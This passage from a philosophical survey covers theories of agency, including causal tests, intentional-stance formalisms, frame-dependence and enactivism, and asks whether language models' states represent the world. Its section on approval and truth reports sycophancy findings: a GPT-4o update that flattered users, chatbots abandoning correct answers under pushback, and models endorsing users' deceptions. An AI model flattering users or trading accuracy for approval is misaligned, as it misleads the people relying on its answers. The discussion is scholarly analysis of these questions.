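The most demanding theorems concern agents that do well at many things. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, at Google DeepMind, published the first in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). Their theorem is about agents that keep making good decisions when somebody changes how their environment works.

Suppose an agent uses a barometer to decide whether to carry an umbrella. If someone has pushed the needle down by hand, an agent that knows only that a falling needle goes with rain will take the umbrella, while one that knows that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather will ignore the needle. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's decisions stay close to the best possible over a large enough set of such changes, we can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from those decisions. The model covers everything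 that affects how well the agent does, and it is exact if the decisions are perfect.

They assume that the agent learns what change has been made and that its decision doesn't alter the conditions its success depends on, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't alter the weather. They also assume that no single decision is best in every case, which rules out the paperweight.

In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a companion result for agents that do affect their environment. The result assumes that the agent pursues goals with many steps and that its chance of achieving each goal is close to the best possible. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them fully, that the environment's rules don't change, and that any state can be reached from any other.

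The proof gives a method for extracting the agent's model. Suppose pulling a lever on a coffee machine produces coffee 70% of the time. The agent succeeds if it presses a blue button and then gets at most *k* coffees from ten pulls, or if it presses a red button and then gets more than *k*. Blue would succeed about 35% of the time if *k* is 6 and about 62% of the time if *k* is 7, so a good agent switches from red to blue when *k* rises from 6 to 7. From this switch, we can infer that the agent treats the chance of coffee as roughly 7 in 10. Longer goals give more precise estimates, with a worst-case error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. By repeating this for every state and action, we can reconstruct how the whole environment works.

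Agents that care only about the next step needn't contain any such model. If an agent always knows which action is most likely to produce coffee now, its choices reveal how it ranks actions but not the probabilities behind the ranking. This agrees with Berke and colleagues' simulations and Wentworth's theorem. A system must preserve a lot of structure to meet a demanding range of goals, but may not need to if the range is narrow.

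These assumptions are strong. No animal observes the full state of its surroundings, and people fail at most long tasks that they have never practised. The theorems therefore imply only that an agent can't be competent at a wide enough range of tasks unless its policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains the same information as a detailed world model. They don't imply that every successful creature contains such a model.

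Containing that information may not be the same as representing the world. A device could look up its actions in an enormous table, written by someone else, that lists the best action for every state and goal. It would satisfy the 2025 theorem perfectly, and we could extract from it the probability that the lever produces coffee. But nothing in the device would have to stand for the lever or use that probability to work anything out. Someone who agrees with Shea would want to know whether the device succeeds by using inner states that correspond to its environment. The theorems don't settle this, because they concern only what the agent does.

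They allow for a kind of error, which the encodings in Dalla Riva's framework don't. If the agent switches buttons in the wrong place, the method might give a 60% chance of coffee when the real chance is 70%. Dennett might count this as a false belief about the machine, since attributing the belief would help us predict a great many of the agent's choices. But the number alone doesn't show that the agent has beliefs. Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure people's degrees of belief in much the same way, from the bets they would accept. The people he was measuring already had beliefs, and his method would give a number for the lookup table too.

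## How to tell whether a system is an agent

A device that looks up the best action for every situation always does the right thing, but it seems odd to say that it acts for reasons. The same is true of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, contrast the rock with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the pipe were wider, the rock would do nothing about it. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would charge something different. Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its way of choosing if its actions had different effects. (Richens and Everitt, whose theorem about causal models concerns agents that cope with such changes, are two of the authors.)

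Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. Now an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to going left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed on the right but the ice made it slip three times out of four.

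Further changes show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, it stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared where it ended up only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm can use experiments like these to identify which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. The proof assumes that agents choose the best available option after every change and that the experimenter can make any change the method needs. Without these assumptions, the algorithm may identify agents where there are none.

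### A heater that cools

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. Suppose an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room. If the room is at 17 degrees, the thermostat turns the heater on and leaves it on as the room drops to 15. To keep the room at 20, it would now have to turn the heater on only when the room was too warm. It still follows its old rule after a month in a cold room, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent.

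But if the engineer had told the designers about the heater before they built the thermostat, they would have reversed the switch. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore passes the test. The designers would have had no reason to reverse a switch that wasn't connected to anything, which confirms that they were adapting it for the sake of the room.

Kenton and colleagues say the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a program's parameters so that the program gets more reward. Once training stops, the program generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different program. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Millikan's view is similar, but she looks at which past effects explain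 why a device exists, while Kenton and colleagues look at how the device would have turned out if its effects had been different.

It is less clear what counts as changing one's way of choosing. Suppose the engineer adds a routine that reverses the switch whenever the room gets colder with the heater on. The thermostat now copes with the rewiring. We could say that it has adopted a new rule, or that it always had the rule "do whatever has lately brought the room closer to 20". Kenton and colleagues measure a system's policy after any learning has settled, so the improved thermostat presumably counts as an agent, which is a little surprising given that it gained only one routine.

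### Goals that fit any behaviour

Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance could instead say that the original thermostat still wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but falsely believes that turning on the heater will warm the room.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives a mathematical account of this kind of interpretation. It describes a system by its policy, which is how likely the system is to give each response to each possible series of inputs. A theorist then invents an environment that takes the system's actions, sends back sensor readings, and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't detect. If no other policy would have a better chance of producing at least one success, the theorist may treat the system as believing it is in this environment and aiming for success there. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional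 stance 2* (2025), gives the proofs.

Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, because in an environment where success is equally likely whatever the system does, any behaviour is as good as any other. A deterministic system, meaning one that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, also has a more specific interpretation. The theorist can invent an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible from then on, so that its actual behaviour is the only best one. This doesn't work for a system that acts partly at random, since a random mixture of actions can't do better than the best action in the mixture.

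Any behaviour is ideal for some combination of goals and beliefs, so we can't recognise agents by a special feature of their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues call this result a kind of no-go theorem. They acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank interpretations, so it can't exclude cases like Dennett's lectern.

The framework implies that we may be unable to tell from what a system does whether it is pessimistic or just has a goal that makes only the bad case matter. Suppose we interpret a deaf machine as wanting to ring a bell at least once. Its first attempt works nine times out of ten. If the attempt worked, lever A will ring the bell again, and if it failed, only lever B will ring it. The machine should pull lever B, because its choice matters only if the first attempt failed. It therefore acts as if it were sure of the failure, although its evidence is that the attempt probably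 worked. McGregor and colleagues prove that it is always permissible to attribute beliefs that change in this way, at least if the system has unlimited memory and computing power.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also use the system's internal states. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical problem in which a decision-maker can't see the full state of its environment.) They assign each internal state a set of beliefs, which are probabilities for how things are outside the system. When an input moves the system from one state to another, the new beliefs must follow from the old ones by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence. The system's outputs must also be the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation that meets these conditions.

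The formal versions of the intentional stance require a system's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct, so whether a system can be interpreted as an agent doesn't depend on its actual environment. Dennett's view is closer to relational accounts, because he thought that a believer's beliefs must mostly fit its surroundings. On the formal versions, rewiring the heater makes no difference, because the thermostat's policy stays the same and any interpretation that fitted it before still fits. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat's failure to adapt as evidence that it isn't an agent, but on the formal versions it may be an agent with a false belief.

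### Does agency depend on a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude from difficulties like these that a system is or isn't an agent only relative to a frame, which is a set of choices about how to describe it. They start from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions for agency and divide the last one in two, which gives four conditions: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to pursue it. They argue that we can't apply any of these without making such a choice.

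The first premise concerns the boundary between a system and its environment. Niels Bohr pointed out that when someone uses a stick, we may count the stick as part of her or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. For a program that contains a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only its last few layers. The best policy may depend on which boundary we choose.

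Abel and colleagues support their second premise, about the source of an action, by citing Kenton and colleagues, who admit that their test for agents depends on which variables we include in the causal model. For example, a thermostat counts as an agent under this test only when we include its designers in the model.

The third premise is about goals. We can say that a broken thermostat whose output is always 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring goals that are simple or that help us predict the system. Abel and colleagues treat the choice of this principle as part of the frame.

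The fourth premise is that whether a system adapts depends on the frame. A program that always makes the same move in the same situation adapts in the sense that its behaviour changes with the situation, but not in the sense that its rule changes. Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that it also depends on the frame. They haven't yet defined frames mathematically or proved the claim, and they leave open how we should choose a frame.

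Something can depend on a frame and still be real. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 150 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both descriptions are true, and physics has a rule for converting between them. Abel and colleagues don't have a similar rule for agency, so the comparison with physics is still incomplete.

The argument also moves too quickly from the claim that we must choose to the conclusion that our choice is arbitrary. An enactivist will say that a bacterium's boundary isn't up to us, because the bacterium makes its own membrane. Dennett will say that it's better to attribute a goal that yields new predictions than one that doesn't. And the first premise partly changes the subject, since a woman and a woman with a stick are different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this last objection and reply that their argument rests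 on the other premises too.

The fourth premise has a different weakness. It shows that "adaptive" is ambiguous, but not that agency is relative. Everyone can agree that the program's moves vary and that its rule doesn't. The two frames differ only in which of these facts counts as adaptation. Similarly, we have to decide how tall someone must be to count as tall, but her height doesn't depend on our decision.

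### Unity of purpose and degrees of agency

Abel and colleagues take no position on what representations an agent must have. Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics treats representations as real physical states. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) argues that realists of this kind should add coherence as a requirement for agency. If we attribute goals on the basis of overall behaviour, as Dennett does, we will find goals only where behaviour is coherent to some extent. But if each representation gets its content separately, a system could have many goals, calculate well how to achieve each, and still act in self-defeating ways.

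A warehouse robot could have one mechanism that packs boxes and another that clears the packing table by emptying them. Each mechanism may represent its goal and choose good means to it, but the robot gets nothing done. In a summary published in April 2026, Shea gives the human example of wanting to eat everything at a buffet and also wanting his friends to think well of him. Unless he weighs these goals in a fairly stable way, he will keep undoing what he has just achieved. Shea expects this stability to matter more as systems become more sophisticated, because they have more ways to work against themselves.

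Requiring coherence is a sensible addition, and Shea makes it a matter of degree, so ordinary human inconsistency doesn't stop us from being agents. But his claim that behavioural accounts already include coherence holds only if those accounts exclude contrived goals. On McGregor and colleagues' framework, for example, the robot that packs and unpacks boxes is perfectly coherent, because its goal might be to do exactly that. Excluding such goals requires a standard of simplicity or usefulness.

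In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung goes further in making agency a matter of degree. He profiles each system on five dimensions and doesn't assume that we can always say which of two systems is more of an agent.

A system is goal-directed in the minimal sense if we can usefully predict it by attributing goals to it, as we can with a chess engine but not a pocket calculator. In the stronger sense, it represents how good various outcomes are separately from which actions lead to them, and uses both to work out what to do. Autonomy starts with being able to act without someone else's prompting, and increases as a system relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without anyone's help. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to the value of doing one thing for the sake of another. Intentionality requires acting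 for reasons, which Dung thinks a system can do if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

The profile describes some people better than a single test does. For example, someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy. But efficacy also depends heavily on a system's surroundings. A chess program gains efficacy when someone connects it to a robot arm, even though it plays the same way. This is a reason to doubt that all five dimensions measure properties of the system itself.

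### A program that can die

Some enactivists say that artificial systems don't speak as agents because nothing is at stake for them. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann hold that agency in language requires a body, participation with others, and precariousness, meaning that the speaker's continued existence is at risk. Chen and Chen (2026, *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*) built a program intended to have all three.

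The "Embodied Mortal Agent" is a program whose simulated body is a single number, its health, which starts at 350 and can only fall. It isn't a language model. At each encounter, a scripted partner makes a request. The program can refuse silently, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and propose an exchange. At full health, silence does no damage, appealing without answering lowers health by about 0.25 units, and answering lowers it by about 1.75. Ageing lowers it by another 4, unless the partner decides to protect the program during that encounter. All damage increases as health falls, and the program's life ends when its health reaches zero.

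So at full health, answering is better than staying silent if

1.75 + 4 × (1 − chance of protection) < 4

which means a chance of protection above about 44%. The program has to learn these chances. Some partners tend to protect it if it appeals after a polite request or offers an exchange after a businesslike one, and others have the opposite habits. The program estimates how likely each response is to win protection, using the style of the request and its past dealings with that partner, and favours the response that it expects to leave it with the longest life.

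Chen and Chen let each program live through up to 60 encounters and then experimented on copies of it. In a first group of 200 lives, the programs survived 1.4 rounds longer than versions that ignored the partner's identity and style (95% interval 1.0 to 1.9), a gain of about 5%. A second group gained about the same. Programs that grew up among partners with opposite habits learned opposite ways of responding to the same requests. Health mattered less, since cutting it from about 50 expected rounds of life to 1 shifted only roughly 5 percentage points of probability from some actions to others.

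To isolate the effect of precariousness, the experiment compared the ordinary program with one whose health was restored after every round and one whose health never changed. In all three, giving the kind of answer the partners favoured made protection about 30 percentage points more likely. But such answers left the program healthier for the next round only in the ordinary version. This was inevitable, since restoring the program's health erases any difference the answers made to it. The experiment confirms that the program works as designed, but it isn't much evidence that precariousness creates agency.

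The program would pass Kenton and colleagues' test if its partners changed their habits, because it would learn the new ones. But if protection started to harm the program, it would keep requesting protection, because its model of its own body is fixed.

Chen and Chen say that the program and six earlier systems have linguistic agency by their definition. They also acknowledge that the program's body has one dimension, its partners are scripted, and it doesn't produce itself or generate its own standards. Enactivists consider this last limit decisive. A bacterium that runs out of energy falls apart because it can no longer maintain its membrane. The program stops because its designers wrote a rule that ends the run when a certain number reaches zero, and without that rule it would keep running just as well.

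### Four cases

The table below applies these tests to a thermostat, a bacterium, a conversing lookup table, and a chess program that has finished training by reinforcement. The lookup table comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 described a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Nobody could build a list that long, but a machine that had one would converse as well as a person.

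Suppose the machine's jokes, which used to amuse people, begin to offend them. If someone complains, the machine will probably apologise and stop, because sensible conversations include apologies. But it will open the next conversation with the same joke, so this apparent adaptation doesn't last. If each conversation is a separate trial, the machine fails the causal test.

The machine does better on the formal versions of the intentional stance, even when we look inside it. Its internal state records the whole conversation so far, so an interpreter can assign each state the beliefs a rational listener would have after that conversation. Those beliefs will change as Bayes' theorem requires. Biehl and Virgo's conditions therefore don't exclude the machine, even though it never works anything out.

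Most of these verdicts are what the tests imply, since few of their authors discuss all four cases.

| Test | Thermostat | Bacterium | Conversing lookup table | Trained chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal test, system alone | Fails | Fails where its response to a chemical is fixed; may pass where its metabolism steers it | Fails, if each conversation is a new trial | Fails, unless it can use changed rules to look ahead |
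| Causal test, with what produced it | Passes, with its designers | Passes, with natural selection | Passes, with its programmers | Passes, with its training |
| Formal intentional stance | Many interpretations | Many, but none makes its partly random behaviour the only best one | Many | Many |
| Frame-dependence: the choice that matters most | Whether to include its designers | Whether a fixed response counts as adaptive | Whether new replies from an old list count as adaptive | Whether to include its training |
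| Enactive conditions | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Unity of purpose, for realists | No represented goals to unify | Combines responses to several chemicals, if these count as representations | No represented goals to unify | Easy, with only one goal |
| Agency profile | Minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy | Minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy | Perhaps minimal goal-directedness | Goal-directedness, planning and some autonomy; little efficacy |

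The bacterium may be the most surprising case, because enactivists treat it as a model example of an agent. Like the thermostat with the rewired heater, though, Adler's mutants failed to adapt and kept swimming towards a sugar they could no longer digest.

### Disagreements about the word

We can sort these disagreements by dropping the word "agent" and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Kenton and colleagues and McGregor and colleagues can agree about everything the thermostat does. It will keep cooling a cold room, and its behavior would make sense if the heater still worked. If they disagree only about whether to call it an agent, the dispute is about a word. The choice of word may still matter in practice, because Kenton and colleagues want to identify AI systems that might pursue goals in ways their designers didn't foresee. For that purpose, it is reasonable to care more about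 adaptation than about consistency.

Other disagreements are factual. Biologists can test whether a strain of bacteria stops swimming towards a chemical that no longer feeds it. Programmers can test whether a chess program represents the value of outcomes separately from its habits by giving it a new goal, such as a draw, and seeing whether its moves change without further training. People who use "agent" differently can still agree on how to run these experiments and what they show.

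*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) claims that agency is a real kind whose essential property is the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. If that is right, we can't use the word "agent" as we like, and calling a thermostat an agent is a mistake, like calling pyrite gold. The claim would need evidence that systems with such models share many other properties that thermostats and bacteria lack. They may, but people, chess programs that search ahead and Chen and Chen's mortal program all predict the results of their actions, and they don't obviously have much else in common.

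Agents are hard to identify partly because of the cases philosophers start from. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that they have tended to treat human intentional action as the standard case, which makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. Starting with bacteria instead makes it hard to explain human actions such as going on hunger strike.

Dropping the word "agent" wouldn't settle one disagreement, and probably no experiment would either. Enactivists think that things can go well or badly for a bacterium itself, but for a thermostat only by its owner's standard. Chen and Chen's program is a hard case because its designers chose the standard, but the program's own future depends on meeting it. Dennett's story of the robot that carries a sleeper to the 25th century makes it hard to exclude the program just because somebody designed it. A better enactivist argument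 is that the program's health is only a number that its designers decided to check, whereas a bacterium's energy keeps the bacterium going.

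## Language models in conversation with people

Unlike Chen and Chen's program, which can choose among only a few responses but has something to lose, a chatbot can discuss almost anything and has nothing comparable at stake. Suppose someone planning a holiday asks a chatbot where the Eiffel Tower is, and it replies, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." The sentence is true, and she can use it to plan her trip. But we can still ask whether anything inside the model represents the tower as being in Paris, and whether the chatbot did anything in replying or text merely came out of it.

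### Three candidate niches

On a relational account, any mental content a language model has depends on which environment it fits. In the first round of training, that environment is text. The word after "The Eiffel Tower is in" is usually "Paris", but in a novel about thieves who steal the tower it might be "Rome", and the correct prediction would then be "Rome". The tower's real location matters to the prediction only because it affects what people write.

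In post-training, the environment includes the people who rate replies. Asked where the Eiffel Tower is, they prefer the reply "Paris" because they believe the tower is there. If they all believed it was in Lyon, they would prefer "Lyon". Once the model is in use, its environment is the people it talks to. A holidaymaker who asks about the tower wants to get there, while someone else may want to win a bet or hear a joke.

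The standards of success in these environments usually agree about the tower, so it is hard to tell which one matters. If engineers secretly moved it to Lyon tonight, "Paris" would still be the best continuation of nearly all existing text about where it is, and the raters would still have approved that answer, but the holidaymaker would get off the train in the wrong city. The model's reply would be false because the English sentence would be false. It is less clear whether the model would have misrepresented the tower or would still be doing well at the only thing it was trained to do.

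The theories from earlier sections differ on the inner state that produced the reply. Most of the conclusions below follow from the theories but were not drawn by their authors, few of whom applied them to chatbots.

| Account | The state behind the reply | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Success semantics | Has no content of its own unless the model has desires | Whether post-training produces anything like a desire |
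| Millikan | About the tower, if training favoured true replies | What explains why training kept the state |
| Neander | Probably about words | What the network can respond to, which is tokens |
| Shea | About the tower, if that explains success at a task involving the tower | What the model's task is |
| Bickhard | About how the conversation will go | Whether the model can detect a failure |
| Ecological psychology | No perception of the tower, though the reply helps the user to act | Whether the model has surroundings to explore |
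| Enactivism | Makes no sense of anything | Whether the model maintains itself |
| Hutto and Myin | Has content only if the model takes part in a practice with public symbols | What counts as taking part |
| Dennett | A belief that the tower is in Paris | How well attributing the belief predicts behaviour |
| Davidson | Not a thought | Whether model and user both respond to the tower |
| Egan | About words or the tower, depending on the gloss | What an investigator wants to explain |
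| Internalism | Fodor: only derived content. Phenomenal intentionality: none without experience | Whether the model has original content or experience |

### What the model's states are for

For Millikan and Shea, the content of a model's states depends on what those states are for. *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (Patrick Butlin, 2021) argues that a model trained only to predict text performs only linguistic tasks, so its states have functions only within language. A state that makes "Paris" likely after "The Eiffel Tower is in" performs its function if "Paris" comes next, wherever the tower is. Butlin is more hopeful about chatbots, because they may have tasks that concern the world outside language.

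Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus story, discussed in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025), makes a similar point. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it breaks the cable and starts answering one of the people itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal with one.

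Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, answer in two steps. The first addresses the model's lack of contact with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they learned of it from others, who had learned of it from others in turn. A model's training text also comes from people who dealt with the things they wrote about, so the model is one more link in a chain of testimony that leads back to those things.

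To have content, a state also needs a standard by which it can be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for that standard in the model's functions. They call next-token prediction its proximate function and ask whether it also has ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens. In the kind of post-training they describe, people rank the model's replies by criteria that usually include truthfulness, and a second network learns to predict the rankings and scores further replies. If the rankings depend partly on whether replies match the facts, the model acquires the function of producing true replies, and a false reply is a failure to perform that function.

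Coelho Mollo and Millière think a prompt can also create a temporary function of this kind, for example by listing a few colour names with their numerical codes and leaving the next code for the model to fill in. Adding cameras to a model would not, in their view, have the same effect. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network could produce convincing recordings, but its function would still be to predict recordings. They conclude that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for states to be about the world. They don't claim that a model with such states understands anything.

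### Approval and truth

One objection is that raters can't compare a reply with the world, only with what they believe or can look up. So perhaps post-training selects for approval, and a reply fulfills its function if people like it. A model that sacrifices accuracy to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophantic.

There is good evidence that the replies people approve of are not always true. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with a user's mistake to a correct one, and that networks trained to predict people's preferences sometimes scored such a reply higher. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it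 had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

Two other studies from 2025 measured sycophancy in several models. Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three chatbots questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The chatbots switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases and from wrong to right in about 44%. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. Participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the model again.

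None of this immediately refutes Coelho Mollo and Millière, since a thing can have a function that it often fails to perform. They could add that approval plays the same role in post-training as survival does in evolution. Survival explains why there are still hearts, but a heart's function is to pump blood. Similarly, if replies about the tower were approved because they were true, truth may be their function, and approval only explains why training favoured them.

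This is a good reply, but it also applies to flattery. When people show a model a bad poem, its responses may win approval by praising the poem. By the same reasoning, their function is then to praise it, and a model that calls the poem wonderful has performed that function. The most plausible conclusion is that post-training gives a model different functions for different topics. True answers to questions like the holidaymaker's usually please people, so the model's answer has a fairly good claim to be about the tower. If she had insisted on Lyon and the model had agreed, the function of that second answer would be much harder to identify. Training may have included too few similar exchanges to settle it, just as the history of Dennett's word "glug" didn't settle whether it covered acetylene.

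Flattery can't influence a program that compares a model's answer with one on file. Developers use such checks for much mathematics and code, which lets them select for correctness much more directly. But the program still rewards a match with the file, so if the Eiffel Tower were moved and the file still gave its location as Paris, the model would be rewarded for a false answer.

### What probes and edits show

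*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model only predicts text, so we needn't look inside it for anything else. This argument leaves out post-training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Knowing that evolution favoured animals that left descendants doesn't tell us how a scrub jay finds its worms.

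In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all the conditions they take from several theories of representation. These conditions require a model's inner states to carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

For the first condition, they cite a small network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probe was a separate, simpler network whose only input was the first network's internal activity. It misclassified only 1.7% of squares.

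An experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) bears on the second condition. They changed some of a model's parameters so that it would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". When prompted about getting to the tower from Berlin, the edited model described a train journey to Rome, and it also placed the tower opposite the Vatican. So the edit changed something the model uses in several contexts, not just one stock phrase. Other researchers later found that such edits often fail to carry over to facts that follow from the changed one. A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would also fail to update some related beliefs, but probably fewer.

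Williams examines the condition about structure. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple probe could read the locations of places and the dates of events from models' internal activity. How models process colour words also modestly matches how similar the colours look. Williams stresses that such matches are easy to find and prove little unless the system's use of them explains its success at a task, which Shea also requires.

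A match with the world may also be a by-product of a match with patterns in text. Texts that mention the Eiffel Tower often mention the Louvre too, and seldom the Sydney Opera House. If a model's inner states mirror these patterns, they will roughly mirror geography as well. Which match matters depends on what the model is supposed to do. The match with text explains its success if its task is to predict text, but the match with geography explains it better if its task is to tell people how far they have to travel. Williams takes seriously the possibility that models trained only on text represent the world in this way, but whether they do depends on whether they can have tasks like telling people distances. So the evidence from structure still depends on the dispute about function, which it at first seemed to avoid.

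Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes have a similar difficulty. Researchers have trained probes to detect from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. An early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negative ones, so it might have worked for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" but not for "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome". Later probes do better. But experts also believe most of the sentences that researchers label as true, so a probe that separates these from false ones may have found a state that tracks expert opinion. This is the disjunction problem again. Adding more sentences that experts judged correctly won't solve it, but testing probes on sentences about which experts were wrong might.

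### Meaning without a mind behind it

Perhaps we can say that a model's reply is about the Eiffel Tower without settling whether the model has mental content. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that philosophers have mostly applied the wrong theories. They ask whether a model meets the conditions for mental content, when the question is whether its words mean anything. Words get their meaning from a linguistic system that existed before any particular speaker, and a model may be able to use that system even if it has no mental states with content of their own.

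An ant whose path across a beach happens to trace the words "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" hasn't said anything about Paris, because its path has nothing to do with English. A language model's output has the form it does because of how English speakers have used those words. The same is true of a parrot that has learned the sentence, so meaningful use must require something more. But if asked where the Colosseum is, the parrot will still say its sentence, while the model will answer "Rome". The model's words depend on how people use them in combination, including combinations that are new to it.

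One of the two theories that Grindrod applies is Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished people who have dealings with a thing and keep the practice of naming it going from people who only pick up the name from them. Parisians who walk past the tower belong to the first group. Somebody in Ohio who has merely read about it belongs to the second, and her word "Eiffel Tower" still refers to the tower. On Grindrod's view, a model can use names as she does but can't do what the Parisians do. (The other theory is Millikan's account of language, which explains what words mean by what their past use has done for speakers and hearers.)

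This explains well why we can call the reply true without first deciding whether the model has a mind. It also resembles Putnam's point that the reference of "elm" doesn't depend on the speaker's ability to identify trees. But the woman in Ohio has a belief as well as a sentence, and Grindrod's argument is deliberately limited to the model's sentence.

### The enactive case against chatbots

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three enactive conditions for agency to ChatGPT. They conclude that it fails two of them, individuality and normativity, and only partly meets the third, interactional asymmetry.

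It is hard to say which system would be the individual that maintains itself. It might be the network's operations, the growing text they work on, or the hardware, which would run just as well on another job. None of these produces or repairs itself, and engineers keep all of them going.

The model fails on normativity because its standards of success come from the training objective and from raters. Nothing bad happens to the model if it sends the holidaymaker to Lyon. Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a model can often find its own mistakes when a user prompts it to look, but never notices them otherwise. That evidence is now out of date, because models trained to reason at length before answering often stop and correct themselves. DeepSeek reported this in January 2025 in a model that it had rewarded mainly for correct final answers. Barandiaran and Almendros recognise that such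 training gives a model's procedures the structure of purposeful activity. Self-correction doesn't refute their main claim, which is that the purposes are still other people's.

Whether a language model shows interactional asymmetry is harder to judge. Each token the model produces becomes part of what it responds to next, so it partly directs its own output, even though it looks entirely reactive because a user's prompt starts the process. Software that lets the model give itself further instructions increases this effect.

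The case of GPT-4o makes the first two conditions harder to apply. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with a newer model, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many users had complained. Its way of talking had helped to keep it running. On Shea's account, which counts effects that help a system persist, pleasing users might even be one of its functions. Enactivists can reply that the users kept the model available, and that nothing in GPT-4o regulated its replies to ensure its own survival. That seems right, but it is a claim about how this model worked and might not be true of every chatbot.

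Barandiaran and Almendros still think it is a mistake to dismiss language models as parrots. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". The conversation is a real experience for the user, who supplies some of what a human partner would bring, as people do when they imagine talking to an absent friend. But unlike the imagined friend's words, the words on the screen come from outside the user.

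Barandiaran and Almendros also describe a kind of agency that the user and the model share. Suppose the holidaymaker is writing an itinerary and has typed "We'll start at the Eiffel". The software suggests "Tower and walk along the river to the Musée d'Orsay", and she accepts. She had no plan to visit the museum until she saw the suggestion, but the plan now feels like her own. They call this "midtended" agency because the intention forms partly in her and partly in a system that is generating text alongside her. This differs from storing a plan in a notebook, which can't suggest the next step while she is still working out what she wants.

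The idea fits the experience of writing with such software quite well. It doesn't require the model to be an agent, since the plan becomes an intention only when someone who can have intentions adopts it. It is less clear that this is a new kind of agency. The definition allows another person to play the model's part, and couples have long finished each other's sentences. The difference may be that this now happens more often and the user notices it less.

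### Language as something people do together

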